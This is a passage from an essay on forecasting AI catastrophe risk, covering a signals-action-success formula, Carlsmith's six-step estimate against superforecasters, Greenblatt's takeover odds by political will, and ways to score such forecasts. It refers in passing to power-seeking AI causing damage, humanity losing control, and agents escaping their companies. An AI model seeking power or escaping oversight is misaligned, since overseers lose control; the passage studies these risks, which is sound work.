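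The choice of cases affects the estimate as much as the correlation between them does. If the judge also counted the asteroid search and the year-2000 repairs as successes, there would be two successes in five trials, and the rule would give 3/7, or 43%. Both lists are defensible, so the record alone isn't enough to choose between 20% and 43%. It also doesn't show how to count a partial success, such as the prevention of a second Great Depression.

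### Turning the hopeful argument into a number

Muehlhauser's argument for hope, which followed Shulman's structure, had three steps: signals, action and success. It can be written as a formula if we add the possibility that AI turns out well without any special effort:

P(good) = P(no special effort needed) + P(effort needed) × P(signals) × P(action given signals) × P(success given action)

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that no special effort is needed and a 0.7 chance that it is. A hopeful person might put signals at 0.9, action at 0.8 and success at 0.7. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.65. Someone gloomier might agree about the signals but put action at 0.5 and success at 0.3, which gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.39.

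| Illustrative inputs | Hopeful | Gloomy | Gloomy, but alignment is easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special effort needed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Signals | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Action given signals | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Success given action | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Good outcome | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

The first and last columns have the same total for different reasons. Someone who thinks poorly of governments can still expect things to go well if they think AI is fairly easy to control. Two people who both say "65%" may therefore disagree about nearly everything that matters for policy.

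Better signals would not help much. If the signals were certain, the hopeful total would rise to 0.69 and the gloomy one from 0.39 to 0.41. The gloomy person would learn more by finding out whether action works, since if its chance of success rose from 0.3 to 0.7, their total would rise to 0.52.

The historical record is mainly evidence about whether action will happen, and the odds depend on what counts as action. If anything governments do after the damage becomes obvious counts, the probability should be close to 1, since they acted on both covid and the financial crisis. If action must come before the harm, 0.5 is generous on the harsh judge's list. For a permanent loss of control, only this earlier action would count. The record is weaker evidence about whether action will succeed, because the remedies were so different, and it is no evidence about whether AI needs a special effort.

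The steps also affect one another. The chance of success applies only to problems that need effort, which are fairly hard, so someone who estimates it by picturing an average problem will be too optimistic. The formula also leaves out the chance that people succeed without visible signals, but even a one-in-five chance of this would add only 0.014 to the result.

### Published odds on the response

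Carlsmith did a more detailed version of this calculation. He broke the argument for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, estimated probabilities for the same steps.

| Each step assumes the ones above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
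|---|---|---|
| Companies can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Systems seeking power cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
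| Overall | about 5% | 1% |

The damage and the loss of power are the steps that depend most on how society responds. Carlsmith expected plenty of warning shots before a trillion-dollar failure, so such a failure would mean that people had not responded adequately to the warnings. Even then, he gave the world a 60% chance of avoiding permanent defeat, writing that it might get "its act together at that point".

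Multiplying the damage step by the loss-of-power step gives 26% for Carlsmith and about 1.3% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters thought it more likely than he did that companies would build dangerous systems, but their odds that damage and loss of power would follow were about twenty times lower. Not all of this gap reflects confidence in institutions. Carlsmith gave other reasons why the damage might stay small, including limits on what the systems could do, and the superforecasters may have relied on similar ones.

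Carlsmith warned against taking his numbers too seriously. When he tried lower and higher estimates for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Multiplying many steps can also give too low an answer, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Six steps at 90% each come to only 53%. The superforecasters' typical answers for the six steps multiply to about 0.2%, but they said 1% when asked about the whole argument, which shows how unreliable the method can be. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his own overall estimate to more than 10%. His note did not say which steps had changed, so it is unclear whether he had lost faith in society's response or just expected powerful AI sooner.

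Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, isolated the effect of people's response more directly in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by estimating the risk of AI takeover under different amounts of political will. His estimates ranged from 7% with a great deal of political will to 75% with almost none, when hardly anyone is making a dedicated effort. On these figures, nearly all the danger depends on how people respond. They are one person's judgement, but they illustrate what someone would have to believe to think that competence matters more than the technical difficulty.

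In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued for a verified deal between the United States and China to slow AI down, which he considered the least bad plan he knew of. He and his co-authors gave something like it a 5% to 20% chance. Even with the deal, he put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

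A large panel was much less alarmed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. It asked how likely AI was, by 2100, to kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything reached that scale.

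Both groups did expect smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster said 70%. An event that kills 50 people is so much smaller than one that kills hundreds of millions that most small disasters might never grow that large, whatever anybody did. The forecasts therefore don't necessarily show that either group trusts institutions to stop such events from growing.

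The survey's most useful question was when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected a restriction early thought Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos showed that models were already dangerous enough. Those who expected it late thought companies' own restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release. The American ban in June on giving foreigners access to Mythos did not count, because the model was already out.

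This forecast covers only whether a government will restrict a release. The government could still choose the wrong model or act too late. The wording of a question can also greatly change the answer. When researchers asked people in 2023 for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the median was about 750,000 times smaller.

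### How could anyone score these forecasts?

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 75% forecast scores 0.0625 if the event happens and 0.5625 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes a newer version that converts this to a scale where 50% is no better than always guessing even odds and 100% is perfect foresight.

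Scoring forecasts hardly works for the catastrophe itself. If it happens, there may be nobody left to calculate the scores. If it hasn't happened by 2070, someone who gave it a 1% chance will score 0.0001 and someone who gave it 10% will score 0.01, but one safe outcome can't show which of them judged the risk better.

Scoring the earlier steps makes more sense. By 2030 anybody will be able to check whether a government has restricted a release, and by 2035 whether Barnett was right about federal rules on deceptive models. Other questions could cover whether companies report incidents within New York's 72-hour limit, how long they take to notice that their agents have escaped, and whether the signatories of the White House accord meet their deadlines. One answer would be weak evidence of who understands how institutions behave, but fifty would start to show it. The questions need exact wording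 and an agreed judge before the event, since a government can describe almost anything as a restriction.

Accurate near-term forecasts may not settle the larger dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, so their scores are no reason to prefer either group's view of the distant future.

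It would help to find early questions whose answers ought to change people's minds about later ones. From May 2022 to October 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with conditional trees, which are meant to find such questions. A forecaster might give an AI catastrophe a 10% chance if no government restricts an AI release by 2030, and a 4% chance if one does. The answer in 2030 would then change the long-run estimate by an amount chosen in advance. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, asked 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI to look for such questions together. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. They expected one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

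Success is the hardest step to score. If AI turns out well, some people will say that the safeguards worked and others that there was never much danger, as they still do about the year-2000 bug. A forecaster could reduce this problem by writing down in advance what each explanation predicts. If the safeguards matter, for instance, companies that use them should have fewer escapes than companies that have similar models but don't use them. Making that comparison would require honest incident reports from both kinds of company, and so far most of the escapes the public knows about were disclosed by the companies whose models escaped.
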